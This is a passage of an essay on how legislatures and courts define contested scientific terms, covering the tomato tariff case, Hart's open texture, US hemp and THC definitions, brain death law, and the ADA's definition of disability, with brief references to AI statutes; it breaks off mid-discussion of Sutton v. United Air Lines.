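# How law has handled contested scientific definitions, and what that implies for AI statutes

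## What a legal definition must do, and the ways to write one

A statutory definition fixes what a term covers for the purposes of a particular law. Most cause no trouble, but the hard ones use a scientific term whose meaning scientists still dispute. Legislatures and courts have had to decide when a person is dead, what counts as a disability, which animals make up a species and, in the past few years, which artificial intelligence (AI) models are capable enough to need their own rules. They could rarely wait for the research, because a doctor needs to know immediately whether a patient on a ventilator is legally alive, and a company needs to know before a launch whether it must report to the government.

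The classic American example is a dispute over the duty on tomatoes. The Tariff Act of 1883 put a 10 percent duty on imported vegetables and let fruit in free. In the spring of 1886, four importers named Nix brought West Indian tomatoes into New York. Edward Hedden, the collector of the port, charged the vegetable rate, and the importers paid under protest and sued to recover the duty. According to the trial record, which Cabinet magazine reprinted in 2006 as *It's a Vegetable, Goddamn It!*, the importers' lawyer read out dictionary definitions and called two witnesses, each with thirty years in the produce trade, who knew of no special meaning that dealers gave to "fruit" or "vegetable".

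The Supreme Court ruled for the collector in 1893. In *Nix v. Hedden*, Justice Horace Gray conceded that tomatoes are botanically the fruit of a vine, as are cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas. But he noted that people grow all of these in kitchen gardens and eat them with the main part of dinner, not as dessert. Since nobody had shown that the words had a special meaning in the trade, the Court had to read them in their ordinary sense.

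Nobody in the case was wrong about tomatoes. Botanists group the parts of a plant by their role in reproduction, and that grouping isn't useful for a tariff on food. The collector also had less freedom than a botanist, who may report that a specimen fits no known group. The collector had to decide whether duty was owed on each crate. Either answer costs somebody money, so somebody will contest it. Both the collector and the importer must therefore be able to apply the definition with what they know at the time.

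The philosopher Luciano Floridi drew the same contrast for AI in *On the Brussels-Washington Consensus About the Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He wrote that a scientific definition gives necessary and sufficient conditions, while a legal one states which technology lawmakers are regulating. He is right about the purpose of a legal definition, but many statutes do list necessary and sufficient conditions. These conditions determine what the statute covers, and something can meet them even if a scientist wouldn't use the statute's term for it.

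### Open texture, proxies and misfit

Falling back on ordinary meaning, as Gray did, helps only when ordinary meaning settles the case. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart explained why it sometimes doesn't in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that forbids vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a pair of roller skates. Hart called this feature of general words open texture, meaning that they work smoothly in most familiar cases but at some point prove indeterminate.

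Better drafting can reduce the problem but not remove it, and Hart gave two reasons. The first is lawmakers' "relative ignorance of fact", since they cannot foresee every combination of circumstances. The second is their "relative indeterminacy of aim". Suppose a child brings an electric toy car to a park that bans vehicles. The lawmakers chose quiet over buses and motorcycles, but they never decided whether to give up a little quiet for children's pleasure. The word "vehicle" doesn't settle the question, so whoever applies the rule has to choose, and that choice makes the rule's aim more definite.

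*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) traces the park rule to a 1958 debate between Hart and Lon Fuller in the *Harvard Law Review*. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones. Fuller denied that the words alone settle even the core, and gave the example of a working military truck that some citizens want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. Any dictionary would class the truck as a vehicle, yet few people think the rule was meant to keep it out. Fuller was defending purposive interpretation, which means reading a statute in light of what it was meant to achieve. One could reply that the rule does cover the memorial and is, to that extent, a bad rule. The choice matters in practice for scientific terms, because judges who read for purpose can repair an outdated definition, while judges who stop at the text leave the repair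 to the legislature.

A rule that covers the memorial is over-inclusive because it applies to a case outside its purpose. A rule is under-inclusive when it misses a case within its purpose, as this one would if "vehicle" left out a noisy drone. Drafters often accept some of both so they can use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the law is meant to address.

American hemp law shows how badly a numerical definition can fail. Hemp and marijuana are the same species. When Congress legalized hemp in 2018, it defined hemp as cannabis, or anything derived from it, containing no more than 0.3 percent by dry weight of delta-9 THC, the main intoxicant in marijuana. The limit was a proxy for whether a product would get anyone high, and it failed in two ways. First, a concentration that is harmless in a leaf can still deliver a strong dose in a sweet, because sweets are heavy.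 Four grams of dry gummy at exactly 0.3 percent contain 12 milligrams of delta-9 THC. Second, the limit did not apply to delta-8 THC, a close chemical relative with similar effects, which manufacturers make from a legal hemp compound.

The delta-8 gap reached a federal appeals court through a trademark suit. A Los Angeles wholesaler that had sold counterfeit delta-8 vaping products argued that the real maker could not own a trademark in an illegal drug. In *AK Futures LLC v. Boyd Street Distro, LLC*, Judge D. Michael Fisher (2022) found the products probably lawful, because the statute separated hemp from marijuana only by delta-9 level. The wholesaler objected that Congress had meant to legalize an industrial crop. Fisher answered that if Congress had opened a loophole by accident, "then it is for Congress to fix its mistake."

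Congress changed the definition of hemp in November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026), the new definition counts total THC, excludes compounds that the plant cannot produce or that were made outside it, and limits each container of a finished product to a total of 0.4 milligrams of THC and anything with similar effects. Reed (2026), in *THC ban takes effect in days*, reported that the first part took effect on November 12, 2026, with most of the rest due on December 11. A single 5-milligram gummy contains more than twelve times the new limit. The definition may now exclude too much, because some oils that people buy for cannabidiol, which does not intoxicate, contain enough trace THC to exceed the limit. The industry's main lobby, which has much to lose, estimates that 95 percent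 of products will disappear.

### Fair notice

The one real merit of the 2018 number was that a seller could know where the line was. In the United States, such clarity is partly a constitutional matter. Under the due process clauses of the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, courts may strike down a law so vague that ordinary people must guess at its meaning. An early case, *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), concerned an Oklahoma statute that made it a crime for public works contractors to pay less than the current daily wage in the locality. Employers paid a range of wages, and nobody could say how far a locality extended, so the Supreme Court held the statute void. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Court stressed a second danger, that a vague law lets police, judges and juries make policy case by case.

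The vagueness doctrine allows some borderline cases, which Hart argued no rule can avoid. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court allowed more vagueness in economic regulation than in criminal law, partly because businesses can study the rules that affect them and ask regulators for clarification in advance. A court might therefore uphold a reporting requirement for companies even if it would find the same wording too vague in a statute that sends their managers to prison.

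### Three disputes that look alike

When people say that experts cannot agree on a definition, they may mean any of three things. The experts may be unsure of the facts. They may agree on the facts but disagree about the concept, that is, about which features make something a member of the class. Or they may disagree about values, meaning what the law should protect and whose interests should give way.

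A delta-8 gummy can raise questions of fact, classification and policy. A laboratory can measure how much delta-8 it contains, and a clinical trial can test whether that dose intoxicates. Even if those facts were beyond doubt, growers and regulators could still disagree about whether the gummy is hemp. The Congressional Research Service notes that growers generally distinguish hemp from marijuana by plant variety, while regulators have used chemical content. The facts also wouldn't settle whether adults should be free to buy a mild intoxicant at a gas station when children may get hold of it and farmers depend on the trade for income.

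Research is still relevant to the other two. Evidence that hemp products were intoxicating people gave Congress a reason to redraw the category, and a concept can lose its appeal once scientists find that the things it covers have little in common. But these findings don't settle where the new line should go, so somebody has to decide. *Nix* is the clearest example, because the parties had no botanical facts left to establish.

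Confusing these disputes leads to bad drafting. A legislature that mistakes a disagreement about values for a lack of scientific knowledge will refer it to a scientific panel, which has no special authority to resolve it. If the legislature treats an uncertain fact as settled, it will write this year's estimate into a statute that may stand for decades.

### The drafting methods

Hart thought that every legal system compromises between two needs. People need rules they can apply to themselves without asking an official, but some questions are better left open until they arise in a concrete case. The methods in the table differ in how much they settle in advance and how much they leave for later cases.

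| Method | What the legislature does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed criterion | States in words a condition that each case meets or fails | Hemp must come from the species *Cannabis sativa* L. |
| Open term left to courts | Uses a general word and lets judges apply it | "Vegetables" in the Tariff Act of 1883 |
| Deference to a profession | Sets a standard and leaves the tests to practitioners | Brain death, which doctors diagnose by their own accepted tests |
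| Delegation to an agency | Lets an agency set or change the content of the definition | The US health secretary determines which compounds have effects similar to THC |
| Incorporation of an outside standard | Points to a text that someone else maintains | The federal drug schedules, which borrow the farm statute's definition of hemp |
| Numerical proxy | Draws the line at a measurable quantity | 0.3 percent THC; in AI laws, the amount of computation used in training |
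| List | Names the covered items one by one | The goods that the 1883 tariff singled out by name |

Incorporation can be static or dynamic. A static reference adopts the outside text as it stood on a certain date. A dynamic reference adopts the current version, so the law changes whenever the outside body revises its standard. Legislatures can also add a review clause or an expiry date to any of the seven methods. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the definition by a set date or at set intervals. With an expiry date, the definition lapses unless someone renews it.

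A legislature can postpone defining a term by leaving it to the courts or by delegating it to an agency. Hart pointed out that under a standard left to the courts, such as reasonable care, people may learn what the law required only when a court finds that they broke it. If the legislature delegates instead, it can withhold penalties until the agency has specified the standard.

That advantage depends on the agency acting on time. The 2025 hemp law combines several of the methods. It keeps a botanical criterion and a percentage, and it leaves the health secretary to determine which other compounds count toward the limits (Wisconsin Legislature staff, 2026). It also gave the Food and Drug Administration 90 days to publish lists, including one that names the cannabinoids the plant can produce naturally. By mid-August 2026, some nine months after enactment, the agency had published none of them,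 and the ban on compounds the plant cannot produce was three months away.

### Six tests

Six tests allow a comparison of these methods, and the hemp definitions give each of them something to work on.

Fit to purpose is how closely the cases a definition covers match the cases the law was made for. The 2018 hemp definition fit poorly, and its replacement may overcorrect. Notice is whether people can tell in advance if the definition covers them. A numerical limit gives good notice, while a phrase such as "similar effects" gives less until an official says what it includes.

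A legal line can be clear and still be hard for anyone but the regulated company to check. In the trademark case, Fisher had only the maker's sworn statement that its liquid stayed under 0.3 percent, and he quoted federal agencies' warning that many cannabis products do not match their labels. A laboratory could have tested a cartridge, but the new exclusion for compounds made outside the plant is harder to police. A molecule of delta-8 is the same wherever it was made, so an inspector would need production records or telltale impurities to tell where it was made.

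Ability to change means how quickly a definition can be corrected when the science or the market changes, and who can correct it. Congress took almost seven years to amend the hemp definition and allowed another year before the amendment took effect. An agency might have moved faster, but a faster route can weaken democratic legitimacy, which depends on whether the people who make the value choices answer to voters. For that reason, Fisher refused to fix the statute himself and replace Congress's policy judgment with the court's.

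The last test is whether the definition is hard to evade. The European Commission's original proposal for the EU AI Act defined AI as software only, and Floridi thought this might push companies into "de-AI-ing" their products, leaving smart features out of fridges and dishwashers to stay outside the law. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the manufacturer gives up. Removing a dangerous feature to escape a safety rule roughly achieves the rule's purpose, but removing a harmless one makes the product worse without making it safer. The delta-8 makers gave up only the one molecule that the statute measured, and kept both the intoxicating effect and their customers.

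## Death: the law fixes the standard and doctors set the tests

Until the 1960s, American law hardly needed a definition of death. Judges took the rule from medicine, and *Black's Law Dictionary* recorded it as a total stoppage of the circulation of the blood, after which breathing and pulse cease. Without a mechanical ventilator, the heart, lungs and brain fail within minutes of one another, so nobody had to decide which failure counted as death. But by the end of the 1950s, intensive care units had patients in deep coma whose brains had apparently stopped working but whose hearts kept beating while ventilators filled their lungs.

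In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, led by the anesthesiologist Henry Beecher, proposed that doctors treat patients in irreversible coma as dead. It told doctors to check for movement, breathing, reflexes and any response to pain, confirm the result with a flat electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity), and repeat all the tests a day later. The committee argued that these patients were a burden on families and hospitals, and that outdated criteria could cause controversy over organs for transplantation. Critics have pointed out ever since that neither reason shows the patients were dead. The committee also thought that legislatures need not act, because courts treated death as a question of fact for physicians.

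In 1968, surgeons in Virginia took a heart from a man with a severe head injury. His brother sued them, and a jury cleared them in 1972. Kansas had passed the first statute defining death in 1970. It let a physician pronounce death when a patient had either no spontaneous heart and lung function or no spontaneous brain function, and it required the pronouncement to come before anyone removed an organ. In 1972, Alexander Capron, a lawyer, and Leon Kass, a physician, objected that the Kansas text seemed to create a special kind of death for organ donors. They separated four levels at which one could define death: the basic concept, a general physiological standard, the criteria that show a patient has met it, and the particular tests. They advised legislatures to write the physiological standard and leave the criteria and tests to doctors.

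Capron went on to direct the staff of a presidential commission on medical ethics, and the division of labor he had recommended became national policy. In 1980 the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers that drafts model statutes for the states, produced the Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA) with the presidential commission and the national associations of doctors and lawyers. The presidential commission published its justification for the act, *Defining Death*, in 1981. A large majority of states enacted the text verbatim or with minor changes, according to *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (2023) by the neurologist James Bernat.

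### The Uniform Act, clause by clause

Under the act, a person is dead after either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors must determine death "in accordance with accepted medical standards".

The commission used "either" because most people die without a ventilator, and it wanted to reassure doctors that they could go on pronouncing those deaths by heart and lungs. Bernat and his colleagues objected within months that this was illogical. They argued that if brain death is death because the brain matters most, then a stopped heart is only evidence that the brain has failed or soon will, so the statute should have had one criterion with two sets of tests. Canada's Law Reform Commission proposed such a statute in 1981, but Parliament and nearly every province declined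 to enact it. Though less logical, the American draft was much more successful.

The act's drafters left "irreversible" undefined. It can mean that nobody could restore the function with available technology, or that the function will not return because it won't restart by itself and no doctor will try to restart it. Writers on the subject now use "permanent" only for the second, weaker condition. A patient who has refused resuscitation and whose heart stopped five minutes ago has permanently lost circulation, even though a team with a defibrillator might still restore it. Capron told Bernat that the commission had used the two words interchangeably and had meant "permanent".

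The commission required the loss of "all functions of the entire brain", and so rejected the view that permanent loss of consciousness is enough. Under that view, people in a lasting vegetative state would count as dead, though they breathe without help and every legal system regards them as alive. The commission softened "all" in its report by distinguishing functions from activities. A function is something a doctor can observe on examination, such as breathing or a pupil reflex, while an activity is the firing of some surviving cells, which may continue after death. The statute does not include this distinction.

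The phrase "accepted medical standards" leaves the tests entirely to the medical profession. The act names no guideline or professional body and gives no way to tell when a standard has become accepted. In effect, the law incorporates whatever doctors currently do. The American Academy of Neurology could therefore issue guidelines for adults in 1995 and replace them in 2010 without any legislature's approval.

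### The hypothalamus

The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, produces vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. Patients who lose it pass large volumes of dilute urine, a condition called diabetes insipidus. If all brain function had ceased, every brain-dead patient not given replacement hormone should develop the condition, but neurologists noticed years ago that many do not. Bernat estimates that up to half keep enough hormone to prevent it. A likely reason is that part of the region's blood supply runs outside the skull cavity, where brain swelling cannot cut it off.

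The accepted tests don't check whether the hypothalamus still works. A doctor establishes that the patient is in a coma with a known cause, checks the brainstem reflexes, and does an apnea test, which means taking the patient off the ventilator, supplying oxygen, and watching whether rising carbon dioxide triggers a breath. A patient can fail to respond at every step and still have a working hypothalamus. That patient is dead under the second sentence of the act, even though the first sentence, on a plain reading, would count the patient as alive.

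The text is hard to defend by calling hormone release a mere activity, because its effect is visible in a urine bag and Bernat, who defends brain death, concedes that it is a preserved brain function. The Academy's ethics committee instead declared hormone release inconsequential. In October 2023 the Academy, with the American Academy of Pediatrics, the Child Neurology Society and the Society of Critical Care Medicine, issued a joint guideline for adults and children. It describes death by neurologic criteria as the permanent loss of function of the brain "as a whole" and allows doctors to declare it in patients who still release these hormones. High-quality studies were scarce, so the panel settled its recommendations by rounds of anonymous voting.

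Experts disagree about the concept of death, and some also disagree about the values behind it, but nobody seriously contests the physiology. Bernat defines death as the end of the organism as a whole, meaning the functions that emerge from the parts working together and belong to no single part. On this definition, a ventilator can keep many parts alive after those functions have ended, and secreting a small amount of one hormone doesn't restore them.

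D. Alan Shewmon, a pediatric neurologist, once accepted this view and became its best-known critic. In 1998 he collected about 175 cases in which the bodies of brain-dead patients had survived for at least a week, one of them for more than fourteen years. Such bodies fight infections and heal wounds, and children's bodies grow. Shewmon concluded that the brain does not create the unity of the organism, since so much of that unity persists without the brain. In 2008 the President's Council on Bioethics found this evidence strong enough to reject the original explanation for the statute. Most of its members still accepted brain death as death, but they argued instead that an organism is dead when it no longer does the basic work of engaging with its surroundings, above all through consciousness and the drive to breathe.

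Robert Truog, an intensive care physician, drew a more radical conclusion in *Is It Time to Abandon Brain Death?* (1997). He thought the concept was incoherent and proposed that organ donation should no longer depend on death. Surgeons could take organs from people who had consented and could no longer be harmed by losing them. Truog was open about the aim of obtaining organs for transplant, which the Harvard committee had mentioned only in passing. Critics usually reply that doctors would have to kill patients by removing their organs, and that the public would then trust neither doctors nor the donation system.

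Shewmon would keep the rule that donors must be dead but change the standard for death. In the Hastings Center's *Revising the Legal Standard for Determining Death*, he and the ethicist Franklin G. Miller suggested that death should require the permanent failure of circulation, breathing and the brain together. They acknowledged that this would end the removal of organs from brain-dead donors with beating hearts, but replied that donation after the heart stops would remain. The loss of organs would still be large. According to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN, 2026), which runs the national transplant system, donors whose hearts had stopped rose from 12 percent of deceased donors in 2010 to 43 percent in 2024. The other 57 percent in 2024, more than 9,000 people, donated after brain death.

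### Nevada names a guideline

For three decades the mismatch was discussed mostly in journals. Then in April 2015 Aden Hailu, a 20-year-old university student, suffered severe brain damage from lack of oxygen during abdominal surgery in Reno. Her EEGs that month still showed some electrical activity. At the end of May she did not breathe during an apnea test, and the hospital declared her dead under the Academy's guidelines, which do not require an EEG. Her father went to court to keep her on the ventilator.

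The trial judge sided with the hospital because it had followed the guidelines. In *In re Guardianship of Hailu*, the Nevada Supreme Court reversed that ruling in November 2015. It found that the judge had not considered whether the guidelines were the "accepted medical standards" in the states that had adopted the uniform act, or whether they measured all functions of the entire brain. The hospital's evidence had not settled either question. Hailu's heart stopped in January 2016, before the trial court could hear more.

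The justices followed the wording of the statute, as Justice Gray had done with the tariff. They could have read it by its purpose instead, since the drafters had plainly meant to let doctors use their own tests. But the act's second sentence governs how doctors apply the standard in the first, and it is hard to see how it could also let them lower that standard.

In 2017, Nevada's legislature responded by requiring doctors to follow the Academy's 2010 guideline for adults, or the corresponding pediatric guideline for children, including later revisions by the bodies responsible. It kept "all functions" of the "entire brain" in the statute and added that doctors don't need the family's consent to determine death. The amendment settled which standards count. It didn't resolve the problem of the hypothalamus, but courts now have a clear instruction to accept the tests anyway. Because the statute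 covers later revisions, on its face it brought the 2023 guideline into Nevada law without a vote, which some state constitutions might not permit.

### Dead in California, alive in New Jersey

An earlier case had also shown how much could depend on a state border. Jahi McMath was 13 when she bled heavily after throat surgery in Oakland, California, in December 2013 and her heart stopped. Doctors declared her brain dead three days after the operation. A court-appointed neurologist agreed, a judge ruled that she was dead, and the county issued a death certificate. Her mother, who believed on religious grounds that a child with a beating heart was alive, moved her to New Jersey in January 2014.

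Under a 1991 statute, New Jersey doctors may not declare death by brain criteria if they have reason to believe that this would violate the patient's personal religious beliefs. They must wait for the heart and lungs to stop. The statute also forbids insurers to refuse coverage because of the exemption. McMath therefore received care as a living patient for more than four years. She went through puberty during that time. After studying videos and examining her, Shewmon concluded that she sometimes responded to commands and no longer met the criteria for brain death. Other neurologists doubted this, and nobody repeated the full set of tests. She died of internal bleeding in June 2018, and New Jersey issued a second death certificate.

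The difference also affected the family's malpractice suit in California. They could claim the cost of lifelong care only if McMath was alive, and in 2017 a judge allowed them to try to prove that she was.

New Jersey's legislature was settling a dispute about values, so its exemption is not absurd, as it would be for a purely biological term. The legislature accepted brain death for the general population but chose not to impose it on people whose faith rejects it. The exemption makes the law less uniform, and uniformity was one of the two purposes of the 1980 act. The standard still works for everyone else in New Jersey, where doctors have continued to diagnose brain death.

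### The revision that stalled

By 2021 the Uniform Law Commission had decided that the act needed revision. The neurologist Ariane Lewis and the lawyers Richard Bonnie and Thaddeus Pope made an influential proposal to name the professional guidelines and their future revisions in the act, exclude hypothalamic functions from those that must be lost, and let doctors test for death over a family's objection. Shewmon and Miller recount that 107 experts, who disagreed among themselves about what death is, signed a statement against the proposal. The signatories objected that following the guidelines carries an unknown risk of declaring a living person dead, and that the apnea test cannot benefit the patient and might destroy an already damaged brain.

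Bernat, who observed the meetings, reports that the commission's committees agreed that where accepted medical practice departs from the statute, the statute should generally change. The alternative was to tighten the tests, for instance by requiring a scan showing no blood flow inside the skull. Bernat expected neurologists to resist this, since they regard brain death as a bedside diagnosis, and there is little data on how accurate such scans are. Stricter tests would also reduce the number of organ donors.

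The Uniform Law Commission's draft *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (2023), which the commission never approved, offered states two options. Option 1 kept the 1980 wording. Option 2 replaced "irreversible" with "permanent", and replaced the reference to the functions of the entire brain with three findings.

| Text | Brain criterion | Source of the tests | Does a working hypothalamus prevent death? |
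|---|---|---|---|
| UDDA (1980) and Option 1 | Irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain | Accepted medical standards | Yes, on a plain reading |
| Nevada (2017) | Same as 1980 | Named guidelines and their revisions | The criterion suggests yes, the guidelines no |
| Lewis, Bonnie and Pope | Loss of brain functions other than those of the hypothalamus | Named guidelines and their revisions | No |
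| Option 2 (2023) | Permanent coma, no spontaneous breathing, no brainstem reflexes | Accepted medical standards | No |

Option 2 is the neatest because its three findings are the ones doctors already look for. It removes the mismatch by lowering the legal standard to the level of the tests. That is also the best argument against it, because a statute that only lists test results doesn't state why a patient with those results is dead, and a court has nothing to check the tests against.

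The draft went further than New Jersey in one respect. An optional section would have let anyone refuse a determination by brain criteria, for any reason, and required hospitals to comply, if the objection was in the medical records or came through a surrogate before the evaluation began. Other optional sections required a reasonable effort to notify the surrogate before testing, and time for relatives to gather before the machines were turned off.

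In September 2023 the committee's leaders paused the work because they had found no wording with enough support to pass in the states. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary in the Hastings Center Report, attributes the impasse to a scientific problem. The original act assumed that the body soon dies once the brain stops coordinating it, and the commissioners could not agree on what to do once they learned that this was false. That is surely part of the explanation, but the commissioners also had a practical reason for caution. A uniform act is useful only if legislatures pass it, and Bernat had warned that this would be much harder in the present political climate than in 1980. Reopening a state's statute would also have given opponents of brain death a chance to remove it from the law. Weeks later the medical societies published their guideline, which included the terms "permanent" and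 "brain as a whole" and did not need legislative approval.

### Britain does without a statute

Parliament has never defined death for general purposes, so British doctors had no "all functions" clause to contradict. The medical royal colleges published brainstem tests in 1976 and declared in 1979 that a patient who met them was dead. Their 2008 code of practice describes death as the irreversible loss of both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe. Bernat credits the neurologist Christopher Pallis with the reasoning behind the British approach, which is that the brainstem sustains both capacities and nearly all signals to and from the rest of the brain pass through it. British and American doctors reach the same diagnosis in almost every case, but they can differ when, rarely, a stroke destroys the brainstem and spares the hemispheres above it.

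The courts adopted the profession's standard. When parents challenged it in the Court of Appeal in 2020, the judges treated brainstem death as settled law. This arrangement avoids the American mismatch, but no elected body in Britain chose the standard. It also fails when doctors cannot do the tests. In 2022 doctors could not complete them on Archie Battersbee, a 12-year-old with a severe brain injury, because he did not respond to a preliminary nerve check. A High Court judge, relying mainly on scans, ruled on the balance of probabilities that he was dead. The Court of Appeal sent the case back, and a second judge decided instead that continued treatment was not in Archie's interests.

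### A family that refused the test

In 2026 a Texas family went to court to prevent the tests. Annelise Camp, aged two, nearly drowned in a hotel pool on May 25. According to Texas Children's Hospital's *Defendants' Traditional Motion for Summary Judgment and Request for Oral Hearing* (2026), five days of EEG monitoring showed no definite brain activity, and a neurologist found no brainstem reflexes. Her parents sued on May 28, before anyone had done the formal tests, saying that testing conflicted with their faith and that she needed time to recover.

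The Southeast Texas Record's *Parents lose appeal seeking to stop Texas Children's Hospital* reported that in 2020 a Texas appeals court refused to help another couple at the same hospital after two examinations had found their child brain dead. By acting earlier, the Camps kept their daughter legally alive, because a patient whom nobody has tested is not legally dead by brain criteria, whatever the state of the brain.

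Texas law neither requires a family's consent to the tests nor provides for a religious objection. Thomas Mayo, a law professor, said in The Texas Tribune's *Texas family fights for the right to deny brain death testing* (2026) that no Texas court appeared to have ruled on the legality of the tests. Courts elsewhere have disagreed. Pope's collection *Consent for Brain Death Testing* lists cases from Montana, Kansas and California under the heading that consent is required. The arguments in Texas were largely about values. John Seago, whose organization Texas Right to Life supported the family, called brain death "a shortcut to deprive individuals of the right to life". David Magnus, a Stanford bioethicist, replied that patients who could recover need the scarce intensive care beds.

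The judge avoided the main issue. Her order of June 11 gave the parents two weeks to find another hospital, after which the doctors could use their best judgment, "up to and including" the brain death test. At least 35 hospitals had already refused, and one more would not consider the child without results from the test her parents were trying to prevent. A Louisiana hospital took her on June 24, the day before testing could have begun. She died on August 3, after doctors in another Texas hospital removed her breathing tube. The Texas Tribune's *Houston area toddler at center of fight over brain death testing* (2026) reported that the reason for removing it was unclear. On August 14 Texas Children's asked the court to dismiss the suit as moot.

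The family gained about two months but got no ruling on consent. This is common. Pope's list *Brain Death* includes suits from at least eight states in which relatives won extra time without proving their claim. Magnus told The Texas Tribune that judges usually order hospitals to continue support because they don't want to be the ones to decide that a patient is dead. Steve Toth, a Texas legislator who took up the Camps' cause, has said he will push for a right to contest the test.

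### Restarting the blood

The act's heart-and-lung standard seemed settled until surgeons began to restart circulation in donors. In normothermic regional perfusion (NRP), doctors withdraw life support, wait for the heart to stop, declare death and wait again to be sure the heart does not restart by itself. They then block the arteries to the brain and pump warm, oxygenated blood through the abdomen, and sometimes the chest as well. This helps the organs recover from the lack of oxygen, so more of them are fit to transplant.

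The donor is legally dead because circulation has ceased irreversibly, but the surgeons then restore it. Reading "irreversible" as "permanent" doesn't help much, because the 2023 draft explained "permanent" as "will not be reversed" and the surgeons reverse it on purpose. Defenders can answer that blood does not return to the brain, and that death depends on the brain. The Health Resources and Services Administration's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP)* similarly says that any brain function left at the declaration of death will have stopped before surgeons recover the organs. But this answer uses the brain criterion to defend a death declared under the circulatory one. In effect, it relies on the single brain criterion that Bernat asked for in 1981 and the drafters did not adopt.

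It also makes the procedure depend on keeping blood out of the head. In *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025), OPTN confirmed that blood had unintentionally reached donors' brains in a few cases, which it described as "extremely rare". Its president, John Magee, tightened the advice in *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (May 2026), urging surgeons to cut and drain the vessels as well as block them, and to stop using paralyzing drugs, which could hide an attempt to breathe. He also recommended that a donor who shows signs of life go back to the care team at once. None of this was binding, but a working group was drafting policy that would be. British transplant programs had already suspended the form of the procedure that includes the chest while they investigated. Capron, who helped write the American standard, told NPR in *Doctors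 try a controversial technique to reduce the transplant organ shortage* (2024) that he found the procedure "disturbing".

### Four decades of shared authority

The 1980 act gave nearly every state the same basic rule and has lasted through more than forty years of change in intensive care. Doctors could improve their tests as they learned more, and families, insurers and prosecutors could rely on the result. A statute that fixed the Harvard committee's tests in 1970 would have needed repeated amendment, and some legislatures would have fallen behind.

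The act's main defect was avoidable. The drafters wrote a standard, "all functions of the entire brain", that was stricter than the tests they expected doctors to use. They put the distinction that would have reconciled the two in a report, which courts need not follow. Kansas had managed with "spontaneous brain function", which is vaguer and therefore harder to contradict. The act also had no review clause, so nobody was responsible for comparing the text with the tests as evidence about the hypothalamus accumulated. The Nevada Supreme Court eventually made that comparison in a case about one patient, thirty-five years after the drafting.

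The deference clause was also used for questions that medical training does not answer. Neurologists can establish how many patients still produce vasopressin, but whether that hormone matters to being alive is a conceptual question, and whether a hospital may test a child over her parents' objection is a question of values. New Jersey's legislature openly decided how to treat objections of conscience in 1991, and Nevada's decided whether consent was required in 2017. The Texas legislature had decided neither question, and a trial judge there could offer only a two-week delay.

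## Disability in civil rights law: a broad term narrowed by courts and restored by Congress

When Congress banned discrimination against disabled people in the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990, it relied on judges to decide who counted as disabled, whereas the states had relied on doctors to determine death. Doctors can diagnose a spinal condition, but they have no special authority on how much it must affect someone before that person counts as disabled.

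People can agree about a spinal injury and its effects and still disagree about what the disability is. On the medical model, disability is a defect in a person's body or mind, and the remedy is treatment. The social model, which British activists developed in the 1970s, separates impairment, such as the injured spine, from disability, the disadvantage that society adds by building steps without ramps. Suppose a wheelchair user can't get into a courthouse. Supporters of both models would accept the same X-rays and floor plan, but supporters of the medical model would say she is shut out because she cannot walk, while supporters of the social model would blame the lack of a ramp. Another scan would not settle that disagreement. Critics of the social model, some of them disabled, reply that pain and fatigue would remain even if every building had a ramp.

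Estimates of the number of disabled Americans depend heavily on how disability is defined. In *Sutton v. United Air Lines, Inc.* (1999), the Supreme Court described a 1986 report by the National Council on Disability, a federal advisory body. The estimates in it ranged from 22.7 million, counting people who reported limits on their ability to work, to 160 million, counting everyone with a condition that impaired health or normal function.

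Supporters of disability rights disagree about the concept too. Travis (2012) explains in *Impairment as Protected Status* that some see disabled people as a subordinated minority, while others see disability as a continuum that includes everybody. The first view requires a definition that excludes most people, but the second hardly requires a definition.

### A definition borrowed from 1973

Under the ADA, a person has a disability if they have a physical or mental impairment that "substantially limits" one or more major life activities, have a record of such an impairment, or are regarded as having one. The first criterion starts from the body, as the medical model does, while the third depends on other people's attitudes, which is closer to the social model.

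Congress took these words almost verbatim from the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which banned discrimination by recipients of federal money. When officials wrote regulations for that act in 1977, they listed the body systems and life activities it covered but concluded that they could not yet define "substantially limits". The missing definition caused few problems at first because, as Benfer (2009) notes, the parties typically did not dispute whether the plaintiff was disabled, so courts only had to decide whether the defendant had discriminated. In 1987 the Supreme Court took a broad view of disability in the case of a Florida teacher whom a school board had dismissed because of tuberculosis, writing that society's myths and fears about disease are "as handicapping as are the physical limitations" themselves.

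Congress made two choices in the ADA in 1990 that later caused trouble. It authorized several agencies to write rules for particular parts of the act, but gave none of them express authority over the definition of disability. It also opened the act with a finding that "some 43,000,000 Americans" had disabilities.

### How the Court narrowed it

Karen Sutton and Kimberly Hinton were twin sisters and qualified pilots, both severely short-sighted. With glasses they had 20/20 vision. United Air Lines turned them down in 1992 because it required at least 20/100 vision without glasses. They sued, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether to consider their vision with or without glasses when judging if they were disabled. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA's employment rules, and several appeals courts had said it should be judged without glasses.

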